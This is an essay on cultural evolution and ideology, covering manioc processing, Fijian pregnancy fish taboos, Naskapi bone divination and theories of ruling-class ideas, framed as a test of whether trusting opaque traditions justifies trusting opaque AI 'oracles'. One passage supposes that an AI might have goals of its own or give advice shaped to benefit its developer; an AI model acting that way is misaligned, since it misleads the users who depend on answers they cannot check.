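# Traditions shaped by interested elites: a challenge to the idea that cultural evolution has no designer

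## Traditions that work although nobody designed them

Cultural evolution is the change in a population's practices and beliefs as people copy, keep or impose some variants more than others. The basic idea comes from biology. Recipes, tools, taboos and rituals differ between people and between groups. Some variants spread, others die out, and after many generations a population can end up with practices that suit its surroundings very well, although none of its members ever worked out why. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has done much to popularize this view with his book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* (2016), the book's central claim is that cultural evolution can produce complex adaptations that nobody designed, or understood before they existed.

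The view matters beyond anthropology because it could be extended to artificial intelligence (AI). If it is reasonable to follow a tradition whose workings nobody understands, perhaps it is also reasonable to follow an AI whose answers nobody can check. One reply is that traditions grew up without a designer, whereas companies with their own interests build AIs. But priests, kings and elders have all helped set rules for other people, so the claim that traditions had no designer needs testing. A fair test starts with the cases that best support the claim.

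### Manioc and the slow poison

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root crop that grows well on poor soils and in dry places. Its tubers can poison people because they contain cyanogenic glucosides, which release hydrogen cyanide when eaten. The dose can be high in "bitter" varieties. The same compounds keep insects and other pests off the plant, which helps explain why farmers put up with them. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, report that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mostly high-cyanide cassava although low-cyanide kinds are available. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, report the same preference among most indigenous farmers in Amazonia.

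Making the root safe takes days. Henrich describes the Tukanoan method in a chapter reproduced, with a commentary, in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them. This work takes up about a quarter of a Tukanoan woman's day.

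The argument depends on the difference between acute and chronic cyanide poisoning from manioc. Acute poisoning causes diarrhoea, stomach trouble and vomiting. Chronic poisoning develops over years and can cause goitre, nerve damage, paralysis of the legs and a weakened immune system, even when the food has always tasted fine. Boiling alone removes or reduces the bitterness and prevents the acute symptoms, but not the chronic ones.

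Henrich then imagines a Tukanoan mother who concludes that the procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste, and starts leaving out steps. The food tastes right, nobody falls ill, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later the family develops symptoms of chronic poisoning. Even then she would have little reason to suspect the cause, because she has eaten the dish for years without trouble and, where the old method works, will rarely have seen a poisoned person. Her experiment was sensible, but the harm took too long to appear for her to notice it in time.

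Henrich calls this causal opacity, meaning that the followers of a practice cannot tell how, or whether, it produces its effects. Maize is another example. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal, and the alkali in the ash frees niacin, a vitamin whose lack causes the disease pellagra. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich 2023) recounts that when people were asked about the ash, they said that it was their custom and that the dish did not need it. Europeans and Americans who adopted the crop left out the alkali. *Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success* (Scott Alexander) cites official figures that three million Americans developed maize-related vitamin deficiencies and up to a hundred thousand died. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath) describes a similar case on a smaller scale, that of the explorers Burke and Wills, who set out to cross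 Australia in 1860. Stranded and hungry, they saw Aboriginal people making bread from a fern called nardoo and began living on it themselves. They did not copy the processing, and both men died, poisoned and starved although they seemed to be eating enough calories.

Mercier and Morin suggest in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that fully processed manioc may simply taste better. Cooks would then have a reason to follow the tedious steps at every meal, without having to trust tradition. Henrich could answer that boiling already deals with the bitterness, so the dispute may depend on how manioc that has only been boiled tastes to people who grew up on the fully processed kind. Even if Mercier and Morin are right, the processing protects people from a danger they do not have in mind, and it still has no known planner. But the example would no longer show that people must copy blindly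 to get the benefit, which is the lesson an analogy with AI needs.

The medical evidence is also incomplete. Henrich notes that societies in the Americas that have eaten bitter manioc for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic poisoning, and he credits the way they process it. That seems likely, though the rest of their diet or some inherited tolerance might partly explain the absence of poisoning.

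### Copying in place of planning

The usual explanation of how people arrived at such a recipe when nobody could have reasoned it out starts from the fact that learners do not copy at random. Henrich sorts their learning biases into two kinds. Content biases draw attention to certain subjects, including food, animals, sex and gossip, while context biases draw it to certain people. Learners prefer to copy people who are skilled or successful, who share their sex or ethnic group, or whom others already admire (prestige bias). They also tend to do whatever most of their neighbours do (conformist bias).

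Henrich and Henrich, in *Adaptive Taboos*, use a thought experiment to show how such habits could produce a good diet. They imagine a community with one staple and twenty other foods, ten wholesome and ten harmful. Each wholesome food makes people who eat it slightly healthier and more successful, and so slightly more likely to be copied. Each harmful food does the reverse. Learners copy the eating habits of people who seem to be thriving, without needing to know which food does what, and over the generations the community drifts towards eating the ten wholesome foods and avoiding the ten harmful ones. Mistakes remain most common for foods that do only a little good or harm.

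The advantage need not be large. Suppose people who follow a practice attract 10 per cent more imitators than people who do not. The ratio of followers to non-followers then grows by a tenth with each round of copying, so a practice that starts with one person in a hundred reaches ninety-nine in a hundred after just under a hundred rounds. If a round is a generation, that takes roughly 2,400 years. Manioc farmers have had that long, and the spread could be much faster where people also copy neighbours and elders within a lifetime.

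Copying alone is not enough, however. Henrich and McElreath explain why with a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in which some people learn by trial and error and others save themselves the effort by copying. Copiers do very well while they are rare. As they multiply, fewer people find out what currently works, and the population's habits lag behind a changing environment. The copiers' advantage shrinks until both kinds of learner do equally well, and the population is then no better off than if everyone had learned alone. Social learning makes the population better off only if it lets knowledge accumulate beyond what one person could discover in a lifetime, or if it makes individual learning more efficient. So someone has to keep producing new variants, by accident or on purpose, because a population that only copied perfectly could not adapt when its environment changed.

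In a second kind of sorting, called cultural group selection, practices spread because the groups that have them outlast other groups, absorb them or are copied by them. Manioc processing can spread without it, since a family that prepares its food badly suffers the harm itself. Group selection matters more for practices that burden the individual and benefit the group, such as a duty to share meat or to fight for one's neighbours. Within a group, shirkers may do better than people who comply, and the duty would then fade as people copied the successful. It can still spread if groups that keep it survive droughts and wars more often. But a practice can strengthen a group while leaving some of its members worse off, and critics charge that models of this kind leave out power.

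In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book, Clarke and Heyes (2017) find it reasonable to credit culture with human success but doubt his account of the psychology behind it. They point out that other animals show the same learning biases, and that ordinary attention may be enough to produce them. Older individuals are bigger and successful ones are closer to the food, so both attract attention, and learners learn from whatever they happen to look at. Clarke and Heyes also find it odd to combine blind inheritance with mind-reading, because a learner who works out what an expert is trying to achieve is hardly copying without asking what the behaviour is for. If attention mostly determines whom people copy, a further worry is that people can make themselves conspicuous without knowing anything useful.

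Henrich's own account leaves room for that worry. He distinguishes prestige, the deference learners show to people with valuable know-how, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. He also says that learners check whether the people they learn from act as though they believe their own claims, and he treats this as an evolved defence against manipulation. Such a defence would have been useless if teachers had never had interests of their own. He also accepts that even well-adapted learning can produce all kinds of maladaptive practices.

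The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this line of thought its best-known political form. Borrowing a phrase from Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, he described many institutions as the results of human action but not of human design. People's actions produce language, money and much of the law, but nobody intended the overall pattern. Hayek also thought that groups whose rules happened to serve them better had grown and displaced others, often without any member knowing what the rules did. The lack of an overall designer is compatible with a great deal of self-interest among the people involved. Traders who together produce a market price, for example, each want something for themselves. An institution can therefore lack a designer and still favour some of the people who live under it over others.

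### The Fijian fish taboos

A case for trusting tradition needs numbers as well as stories like that of manioc. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) provides some from three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Large reef fish there can carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a microscopic organism and build up along the food chain. Nobody can detect a toxic fish without a laboratory. The poisoning causes diarrhoea, tingling and weakness, and occasionally kills. The toxins can also harm a foetus or reach an infant through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent had been poisoned at least once.

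Women on Yasawa avoid certain foods while pregnant or breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich read mothers a list of 17 foods and asked which were taboo. Seventy women answered for pregnancy and 61 for breastfeeding. For pregnancy, more than 87 per cent named each of five animals that can be toxic: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Far fewer women avoided any safe food, with roughly 13 to 37 per cent avoiding octopus, freshwater eel, land meat and a few others. For breastfeeding, when women need more calories, only 52 per cent named shark and 30 per cent named turtle, the two least toxic of the five.

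To test whether the avoidances made a difference, the researchers took detailed reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared each woman's rate of fish poisoning at different stages of her adult life.

| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnancy as a whole | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
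| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

Henrich and Henrich put the reduction at 30 per cent in pregnancy and 60 per cent in breastfeeding. The 30 per cent figure fits the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which they separate out because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first months. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that nearly every woman kept the taboos, so they had no group of non-observers to compare. Something else about pregnancy or nursing could have lowered the rates. The women were also recalling episodes from years earlier. But 97 per cent of women reported craving fish, which makes a general loss of appetite an unlikely explanation, at least for breastfeeding.

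Fewer than 5 per cent of the women who keep these taboos mentioned learning anything about them from direct experience. Henrich and Henrich report that, when asked what would happen to the child, some said that shark would give it rough skin and moray eel smelly joints, others did not know, and a few said that nothing would happen. Nearly all the women followed the taboos, but their explanations varied widely, which suggests that women learn the rule first and the reasons later, if at all. Still, the taboos are not wholly opaque. Villagers have a name for fish poisoning and know several of the worst species. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records people elsewhere in Fiji who think that one kind of moray is toxic in a particular season and that the poison is at a black spot on its backbone. *Food taboos*, a general review, suggests that some prohibitions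 began when people noticed that a food made someone ill. Observation may have played a larger part in the origin of these taboos than the phrase "blind copying" allows.

The evidence on who teaches whom is mixed. Most women learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. In two of the villages, almost a quarter also named *yalewa vuku*, wise women with a reputation for knowing about medicine and childbirth, and almost a third named other elders. The theory predicts this pattern for a population already close to the best set of rules, where learners pick up the rules easily at home and then correct them by learning from experts. In the third village, where a luxury hotel employs most adults, nobody mentioned wise women, yet the taboos on toxic fish were the same. Perhaps the hotel is too recent to have made a difference, or perhaps prestige matters less to maintaining these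 taboos than Henrich and Henrich think. They concede in a note that the mechanism works only if the women whom learners admire hold better ideas.

Henrich and Henrich's findings fit badly with the reading that Yasawa's food taboos serve men by reserving prized food for them, although the study did not set out to test it. A reader could suspect this because moray eel and turtle are prized foods, men do the spear fishing, a hereditary chief governs with a council of senior men, and the taboos keep some of the best of the catch from women. But the taboos cover the risky species and spare most fish, including those that the spear fishermen catch most often. They lapse when a woman stops nursing, and they relax first for the least toxic animals, one of which is the prized turtle. Other women teach the taboos, several of them with grandchildren at stake, and the punishment for a breach is a scolding.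 The taboos are about as good an example as the literature offers of a norm that protects the people who follow it.

It does not show that pregnancy taboos work in general. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa who avoid fish, potatoes and peaches while pregnant because they fear consequences that no research has tied to those foods. A woman in either place who relied only on what her elders told her would have trouble knowing whether the taboo she had inherited worked.

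### Burnt bones and caribou

Henrich's most striking example is also his least secure. Naskapi hunters in Labrador decided where to look for caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals until it cracked and scorched. They then held the bone in a fixed position and read the marks as a map.

Henrich interprets the ritual using a simple game called matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices, so the best strategy is to choose at random, with equal chances. Hunters are like the player trying to match, because they need to go where the caribou are, while the caribou need to avoid them. A hunter who keeps returning to where he last succeeded teaches the animals to stay away. People are bad at acting randomly on purpose, but the cracks in a bone could make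 the choice random for them. In Henrich's words, reproduced by the University of Notre Dame, the cracks were "(probably) essentially random" and the rituals "may have provided a crude randomizing device".

Those hedges matter because the reading holds only if several conditions are met. Caribou must learn to avoid places where people have hunted them, and quickly enough to affect the hunt. The cracks must be independent of what the hunters already had in mind, although somebody chose the bone, heated it and interpreted the result, and a hunch could influence any of those steps. The hunters must then have gone where the bone pointed. Even a perfect randomizer might not be enough, because equal chances are right only when the options are equally good. A hunter choosing among valleys should visit the richer ones more often, and a scorched bone has no obvious way of getting the proportions right.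 Henrich explains the logic of the game but gives no tally of hunts with and without the ritual. His hypothesis is ingenious, but it deserves much less weight than the Fijian figures.

One of his remarks matters whether or not the hypothesis is true. He says the Naskapi would probably have dropped the practice, or given it less and less attention, if they had come to think that the bones did not foretell anything. A ritual could thus depend on its followers' false belief about it whether it was useful, useless or harmful, and their confidence would feel the same to them in each case. A ritual whose results need interpreting also gives power to whoever interprets them, and rulers with their own oracles were well placed to see this. The commentary from the University of Notre Dame adds a more general caution that sorting by survival favours practices that help people to survive and have children,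 but not necessarily those that are truer, kinder or more pleasant.

### The comparison with AI, and what a designer does

The argument about AI begins with an analogy between traditions and AI oracles, which are AI systems that people consult for answers they cannot check from their own understanding. People who followed opaque traditions have often done better than people who relied on their own judgement, as Burke and Wills did with nardoo. An AI oracle is opaque to its users in much the same way, so people might do well to follow it.

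The reply is that traditions had no interested designer and an AI has one. An interested designer is a person or group that deliberately creates, selects or maintains a practice and gains when others follow it. As far as anyone knows, no one devised manioc processing to profit from the women who spend their days on it. A developer, by contrast, trains, adjusts and sells an AI system, and the system might also come to have goals of its own. Its users therefore run the risk, which the Tukanoan mother did not, that someone has shaped the advice to benefit himself.

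The historical objection is that many traditions also had designers with their own interests. If so, the contrast between traditions and AI weakens, but the implications could go either way. People may have lived tolerably well under rules that priests and rulers had shaped, in which case a developer with interests is a familiar problem and no reason for special alarm. Or those rules may have served the priests and rulers at everyone else's expense, in which case traditions are no longer a model of safe deference, and the case for following an opaque AI loses its main support. Deciding between these requires knowing who gained from a tradition and who lost, not only that it had a designer.

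The word "designer" covers three activities that are easy to confuse. Someone can author a practice by inventing or rewriting it, choose one existing variant and let the rest lapse, or enforce a practice, whoever invented it. Suppose a king finds a harvest festival in the villages, picks the village's version that suits him, and fines people who stay away. He hasn't authored any of the festival, but he may have shaped it more than any of its forgotten inventors did.

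Even the Fijian taboos, which have no known author, involve choice and enforcement. Wise women pass on some avoidances and presumably not others, and neighbours scold a mother who eats the wrong fish. But nobody seems to profit at the mothers' expense. The reply about AI therefore requires not only blind origins but also that nobody with something to gain later took over the choosing or the enforcing, and how a practice began cannot establish that. An AI developer can design a system and choose which version to release without asking its users. Whether it can also enforce that choice depends largely on how easily users can go elsewhere.

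## Ideology critique and the traditions that support rulers

The idea that somebody invented religion to keep other people in order is about 2,400 years old, but few historians would now defend it in its simple form. If it were true, one of the most widespread kinds of tradition would have had a designer, and the contrast between traditions and AI would fail. The theory of ideology that replaced this idea explains how a tradition can serve rulers who had no part in inventing it.

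### The shrewd man who invented the gods

The earliest surviving version is a 42-line speech from an Athenian play, usually called the Sisyphus fragment. Some ancient writers credited it to Euripides and another to Critias, one of the oligarchs who ruled Athens after its defeat in the Peloponnesian War, and scholars still disagree. The speaker says that people once lived like beasts. They made laws, which stopped open violence but not secret crimes. Then some shrewd man invented gods who see every act and hear every thought. He placed them in the sky, where thunder and lightning already frightened people.

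The speaker describes a designer but does not say the designer profited, except by living in a safer town. The lie helped anyone with something to fear from thieves. The lines also belong to a character in a play, so they may not express the author's own view, and they are not evidence of how any actual religion began.

In *Polybius Book 6.2-11, 43-57*, a translation of part of his history of Rome's rise, Polybius applied the same idea to a real state. He thought religious fear held Rome together, and that the Romans had filled public and private life with ceremony for the sake of the common people. He wrote that a state of wise men might not have needed this, but that a multitude is fickle and violent, and only "invisible terrors" and pageantry could restrain it.

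His evidence, however, is about religion restraining officials rather than the crowd. He compares Greek officials, who steal public money even when ten copyists and twenty witnesses watch over a single talent, with Roman magistrates, who handle large sums honestly because they have sworn an oath. If the magistrates feared the gods enough not to steal, they were believers, and it is hard to picture them staging the ceremonies as a trick.

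Polybius also contrasts Sparta, whose legendary lawgiver Lycurgus reasoned out a balanced constitution in advance, with Rome, which reached its constitution through many struggles by choosing what disaster had taught its people was best. This contrast is fairly close to the modern distinction between design and cultural evolution, although his Romans choose knowingly. Yet he treats Roman religion as designed, though he offers this only as his opinion. Most classicists now reject the view that the Roman elite simply used ritual to overawe the gullible.

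Eighteenth-century critics of the church, such as the philosopher Baron d'Holbach, agreed that religious terrors were invented but condemned the invention that earlier writers had praised. On their view, priests frighten people in order to live off them, and kings protect the priests in return for sermons on obedience. English writers called this priestcraft. Its designers are interested in the full sense, since they gain when others believe. The accusation later entered popular politics. In 1832, William Benbow wrote that superstition and prejudice kept the people from knowing their own worth and power (quoted in Roberts 2024, *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, a history of the concept of ideology).

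Under a theory of deliberate fraud, the first priests would have had to see through a belief that everyone around them was about to accept. Their successors would then have had to keep the secret for centuries or, more likely, would have come to hold the belief themselves, in which case fraud explains only how it began. The theory also does not explain why anyone believed the first liar. The speaker in the play partly recognizes this problem, since his shrewd man puts the gods where people were already afraid. An inventor who does this is mostly working with fears that he did not create.

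### Ruling ideas without a plot

In *The German Ideology*, written in the 1840s, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels account for ideas that support rulers without assuming that anyone lies. They write, "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." Their reason is that the class that controls material production also controls what they call the means of mental production, which would include schools, pulpits and printing presses. People without such means mostly receive ideas that others have produced.

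Marx and Engels also describe a division of labour inside the ruling class. Its thinkers make their living by perfecting the class's illusion about itself, while the other members are busy with practical affairs and accept these ideas without much thought. Neither group has to be lying. They trace the illusions of jurists and politicians to their jobs. For example, a judge who applies statutes all day may come to think that statutes rule the world.

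Marx and Engels give the example of a country where king, nobles and bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) compete for power, and the separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine and passes for an eternal law. Each party presumably has reason to like a doctrine that limits the other two, and none of them needs to think of it as a weapon. Marx and Engels add that a class rising to power must present its interest as everyone's interest, and that this is partly true at first, because other people also gain from the fall of the old rulers. A doctrine could therefore start as a fair description and become ideological later because circumstances have changed, even if its wording has not.

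A tradition can serve an elite that did not design it. Imagine a monastery library in which each generation of monks can recopy only some of the decaying books. The abbot, who comes from a landowning family, chooses the ones he finds edifying. He finds books in praise of patience wise and a tract on the sins of landlords crude. He does not think he is censoring anything. After some centuries, the library holds roughly what landlords would have wanted, although nobody plotted to bring this about.

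The abbot chose the books but did not write them. He chose them on purpose and his family gained, but that gain was not his aim. Whether he counts as an interested designer therefore depends on how strictly one reads "deliberately". Much of what follows concerns people like him.

### The divine right of kings

Ideology here means beliefs or practices that help to sustain unjust power, usually by misrepresenting it. The philosopher Raymond Geuss separated three grounds for calling a belief ideological, which are roughly what it claims, what it does and where it came from. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson 2025), a survey of the field, calls the resulting criticisms epistemic, functional and genetic. One example is the divine right of kings, a doctrine that James VI of Scotland defended in print before he also became king of England. It held that kings receive their authority from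 God and answer only to him, so resistance is a sin.

A critic of the doctrine's content will say that it is false, or that nobody has good reason to believe it. The doctrine presents an arrangement that people made, and could change, as one that God fixed. Buchanan and Levinson describe epistemic criticism more broadly, as criticism of faulty ways of forming, spreading and accepting beliefs. This broader version has the advantage of covering true beliefs, which can also be ideological. In *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, the philosopher Michael Rosen defends his own book on the subject. He imagines people without astronomy who correctly believe that the earth circles the sun, but for a reason that flatters their king, because they think the sun stands for him and the earth for the people he rules.

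Functional criticism concerns the doctrine's effects rather than its truth. If subjects put up with arbitrary taxes because they think resistance would damn them, the doctrine helps to sustain unjust rule. Rosen points out that a belief can have political consequences without being ideological, as the belief that comets foretell misfortune did. To be ideological, a belief must also play a systematic part in sustaining a social order. A royalist could reply to the functional critic that the doctrine kept the peace and that a subject might sensibly prefer a bad king to a civil war. Theology cannot settle this dispute, because it is about who gained and who lost.

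The genetic critic asks why people came to hold the doctrine. Kings had an obvious reason to like it, and so did bishops who owed their posts to kings. If that is why they preached it, its popularity among them is little reason to believe it, even if they never noticed the motive. Whether such an origin is enough to discredit a practice is a separate question.

Only the genetic criticism has much to do with designers. Showing that nobody planned a tradition answers part of that criticism, but it does not answer the criticisms of content and effect, because a practice that nobody designed can still teach falsehoods and support unjust power. So even where a tradition has no designer, that fact gives its followers less protection than it seems to.

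### Whether a benefit can explain a belief

It is much easier to show that a doctrine helped kings than to show that it existed because it helped them. The second claim is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by its effects. Rosen divides the theory of ideology in a similar way. He does not object in principle to its claim that false beliefs pervade oppressive societies, but he sees no good evidence for its claim that such societies produce those beliefs because they need them to survive.

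He compares a society to a species. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks let them reach high leaves, since they can also explain which individual giraffes survived and bred. Marxists, he argues, have no comparable account of how a society's need for a belief leads anybody to hold it. He also objects to some theorists' inference that people who accept an oppressive society must be deluded, and that society must therefore have deluded them. People may accept an unjust order for other reasons, most obviously fear, and even where they are deluded, the delusion may be an accident.

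The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made a similar complaint in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, his study of rationality. He accused Marxist writers of assuming that every institution in capitalist society serves capitalism and persists for that reason, and of protecting the assumption by changing the time scale. A law that costs employers money today can be explained as a concession that will save them from revolution later. If writers can change the time scale this freely, no institution could count against the theory. According to a New York Review of Books piece on his work, Elster holds that it makes no sense to say something takes hold because of its effects until someone shows how the choices of individuals bring this about.

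The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx against this kind of criticism. He explained that a functional explanation attributes something to the fact that, in the circumstances, it would have a certain effect. This does not require a later effect to cause an earlier event. Suppose factories in an industry grow when, and only when, larger factories would be cheaper to run. An observer can reasonably think that they grow because size saves money, even before finding out whether the managers worked this out or the smaller firms went bankrupt.

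Cohen argued that people often know that one thing explains another without knowing how. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone who knew no genetics but saw insects regularly become resistant to new pesticides would rightly conclude that they do so because resistance protects them. He thought a social scientist could be in the same position, for instance when a country's schools keep changing to suit its economy.

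The comparison with insects makes the evidence in social science look stronger than it is, as Cohen partly conceded when he wrote that historians may never record adaptations as clear as the biological ones. Farmers have seen resistance to insecticides appear many times, in many species, where people spray and not where they don't. There are few kingdoms to compare, and their armies, churches and doctrines changed together. Something else may have caused both the doctrine and the king's success. A long civil war, for instance, could strengthen the king's army and also make people eager to believe in a king whom no one may challenge. The doctrine would then appear just when it suited him, even though its usefulness to him didn't cause it.

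One of Cohen's own stories shows how the inference goes wrong. Ten communities without a religion are close to collapse. A prophet visits them all, but only one accepts his teaching, and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, but they have one because they liked the prophet's looks, not because they needed it.

Cohen could have drawn more from this story. Suppose a traveller arrives a century later, when the survivors have founded new towns across the region, and asks why every town has a religion. A good answer is that communities without one did not last. The need for religion helps explain why only the descendants of converts are left, though not why the one community converted. This is cultural group selection on a small scale, and it is at least the kind of mechanism that Rosen and Elster asked for. However, what helps a community survive need not be good for everyone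 in it.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's insistence on mechanisms gives functional explanation a better basis than Cohen's appeal to laws does, although Elster believed otherwise. But according to Herzog (1997), in *Review of On Voluntary Servitude*, Rosen thinks that no version of the theory of ideology, including Cohen's, comes near the ordinary standards of scientific explanation.

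For claims about a particular tradition, Elster's demand seems the safer rule, and it should apply to flattering explanations as well as hostile ones. Even if burning bones did help Naskapi hunters find caribou, that alone would not explain why the Naskapi kept doing it.

### How beliefs come to favour rulers

The simplest mechanism is that rulers notice which beliefs help them and work to preserve those beliefs. Cohen thought Marxists were too worried about being accused of conspiracy theories. He argued that people do not normally invent ideologies for the purposes they come to serve, but that the powerful quite often make a concerted effort to protect an ideology that already exists. He cites the historian Christopher Hill on the English nobles and gentry who defended bishops in 1641. Some of them had no special devotion to the Church of England and said openly that political obedience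 depended on it.

Cohen also quotes Jacques Necker, a finance minister of Louis XVI, who observed that unequal knowledge had become necessary to maintain the social inequalities that had produced it. Cohen would expect a man who thought this to make sure that schools kept producing ignorance where it helped maintain those inequalities. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because members of a ruling class meet at work and socially, and people with similar interests tend to reach similar conclusions.

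Frank statements of this kind are good evidence of what rulers wanted, but not of whether they achieved it. The gentry may have overestimated how much obedience the bishops secured. They rallied to the bishops' defence in 1641, but by 1649 Parliament had abolished episcopacy and executed the king.

Control over teaching can favour rulers even when nobody has a policy of favouring them. Suppose that half of a village's proverbs suit the landlord and half do not. The priest who teaches the children invents no proverbs and tells no lies, but passes on all the convenient ones and forgets or drops a fifth of the others. Few villagers would notice the loss in one generation. If every later priest does the same, the ratio of convenient to inconvenient proverbs grows by a quarter each generation, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25, and reaches about nine to one after ten generations.

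The sum leaves out what parents teach at home and any new proverbs villagers coin, either of which could undo the priest's work. How well such a filter works therefore depends on how many other teachers there are.

Cohen found traces of the same idea in Marx. Thinkers produce ideas for many reasons, and the ideas that persist are those that suit a class able to spread them. Patrons can affect which doctrines survive through what they fund, even if they never read the doctrines. If nobles endow the monasteries that pray for them and the others fall into ruin, eventually most monasteries will pray for nobles. Punishing people who keep rival customs can have a similar effect.

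Filtering fits easily into the theory of cultural evolution, which should trouble the theory's supporters a little. The same process of copying, error and selection that spreads healthy foods will also spread habits that help a landlord if people can learn only from the landlord's priest. The learners may notice no difference between the two cases.

The ruled can also adapt their own beliefs. People who cannot change their situation often feel better if they think it fair, or if they stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A serf who believes that God placed the lord above him has less to resent. Buchanan and Levinson describe a related loop from feminist and anti-racist criticism, in which people act out the role that a stereotype gives them and their behaviour then seems to confirm it.

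This sort of adaptation is awkward for the theory of ideology. It may explain why a serf holds a belief that suits his lord, but it does so by the comfort the belief gives the serf. The lord's benefit is accidental and doesn't explain the belief, though he can help the belief last by paying for the chapel where the serfs hear it every Sunday. Cohen expected such mixtures and thought that most ideologies rest on some blend of manipulation, self-deception and blind conviction.

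### Whether the ruled believed it

The argument so far assumes that the ruled accepted the doctrines that favoured their rulers. The main evidence for this is usually that they obeyed. Rosen quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who thought the puzzle was why most hungry people don't steal, rather than why some do. According to the theory of ideology, they don't steal because they accept the order that keeps them hungry as legitimate. But they might instead be afraid of prison or see no chance of success.

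Marx and Engels were less sure about mass belief than their famous sentence suggests. In the same manuscript they write that the theoretical notions of German philosophers do not exist for the mass of people, and that circumstances have long since dissolved any such notions the workers once had, including religion. This is hard to believe of European workers in the 1840s, but it leaves open the possibility that ideas can dominate books, courts and universities without most people holding them.

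In 1980 the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner turned doubts of this kind into a general attack on the dominant ideology thesis, the claim that subordinate classes take over the beliefs of the class above them and that this holds society together. Roberts notes that many people credit their book with destroying the traditional concept of ideology. They argued that dominant beliefs had mattered mainly to the dominant class itself, and that other people complied largely because they had to make a living. The honest magistrates in Polybius fit this view better than his own, since they belonged to the ruling class. If the sociologists were right, the divine right of kings mainly influenced nobles, clergy and officials, who needed a reason to serve the king and to stay loyal when he was losing.

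Étienne de La Boétie, a French writer of the sixteenth century, had already argued, as Roberts recounts, that custom and trickery kept the common people in their place. But custom does not explain how free people lost their freedom in the first place. La Boétie thought tyranny depended mainly on a chain of people who serve the tyrant for a share of the plunder and hold down everyone else on his behalf. The share they expect gives them a reason to serve him even if they hold no false beliefs about him.

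The political scientist James Scott, another critic on Roberts's list, drew attention to what subordinates say and do when their superiors are absent. A peasant who bows to the landlord on the road may mock him at home, work slowly in his fields and steal some of his grain. In that case the bow is a performance, and historians see the performance far more often than the mockery because landlords and their clerks wrote most of the records. But private dissent is ambiguous too, since a tenant can curse a mean landlord every evening and still believe that there should be landlords.

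People can obey for a long time without believing. Suppose a hundred tenants all think the tithe unjust, but each would refuse to pay only if at least twenty others had already refused. Nobody goes first, so everybody pays, and a visitor would think they were all pious. If the tenants keep their opinions to themselves, each may also think the others are content. Rosen suggests that ideology, if it exists, is more likely to be something like this, where the oppressed lack a common awareness of their interests, than a shared faith in a dominant creed.

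The first people to speak out are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. Buchanan and Levinson observe that those who first challenge an accepted injustice tend to be privileged and able to bear being cast out by their associates. They give the early British campaigners against slavery as an example of people who saw past the beliefs of their time. Others may have seen the same wrong but kept quiet because they depended on their neighbours' help.

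Practices can also support rulers without much help from belief. Roberts calls the textbook theory of false consciousness worthless, but he sees more promise in a line of thought found in the Marxists Antonio Gramsci and Louis Althusser, which treats ideology as institutional norms and practices that shape how people act. A subject who kneels when the king passes helps maintain the king's standing among onlookers, whatever the subject is thinking. Rituals and taboos are mostly things people do, so this view of ideology suits them better than one about doctrines.

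Some psychologists think that the ruled believe more than these critics allow. System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see their social order as fair, and that this can lead disadvantaged people to defend arrangements that harm them. Its strongest form predicts that the worst-off will sometimes defend the order more strongly than the people it favours. Psychologists have disputed that prediction, and what people tell researchers in a modern society is in any case weak evidence of what serfs or the subjects of ancient kings thought about their rulers.

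The answer affects which historical cases bear on AI. Obedience alone does not show that people trusted a tradition. A tenant who paid the tithe only because the bailiff would otherwise take his cow was not trusting tradition, so his case cannot show whether it is wise to trust a source one does not understand. The closest precedents for an AI oracle are practices that people believed in, or followed when they could have ignored them, but that served someone else.

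## How unequal power shapes the rules people follow

Elster argued that anyone who says a belief spread because it suited rulers should show how individual choices made it spread. Models of cultural evolution seem well suited to this, because they track whom people copy and what spreads as a result. But several critics say that these models leave out people who choose for others.

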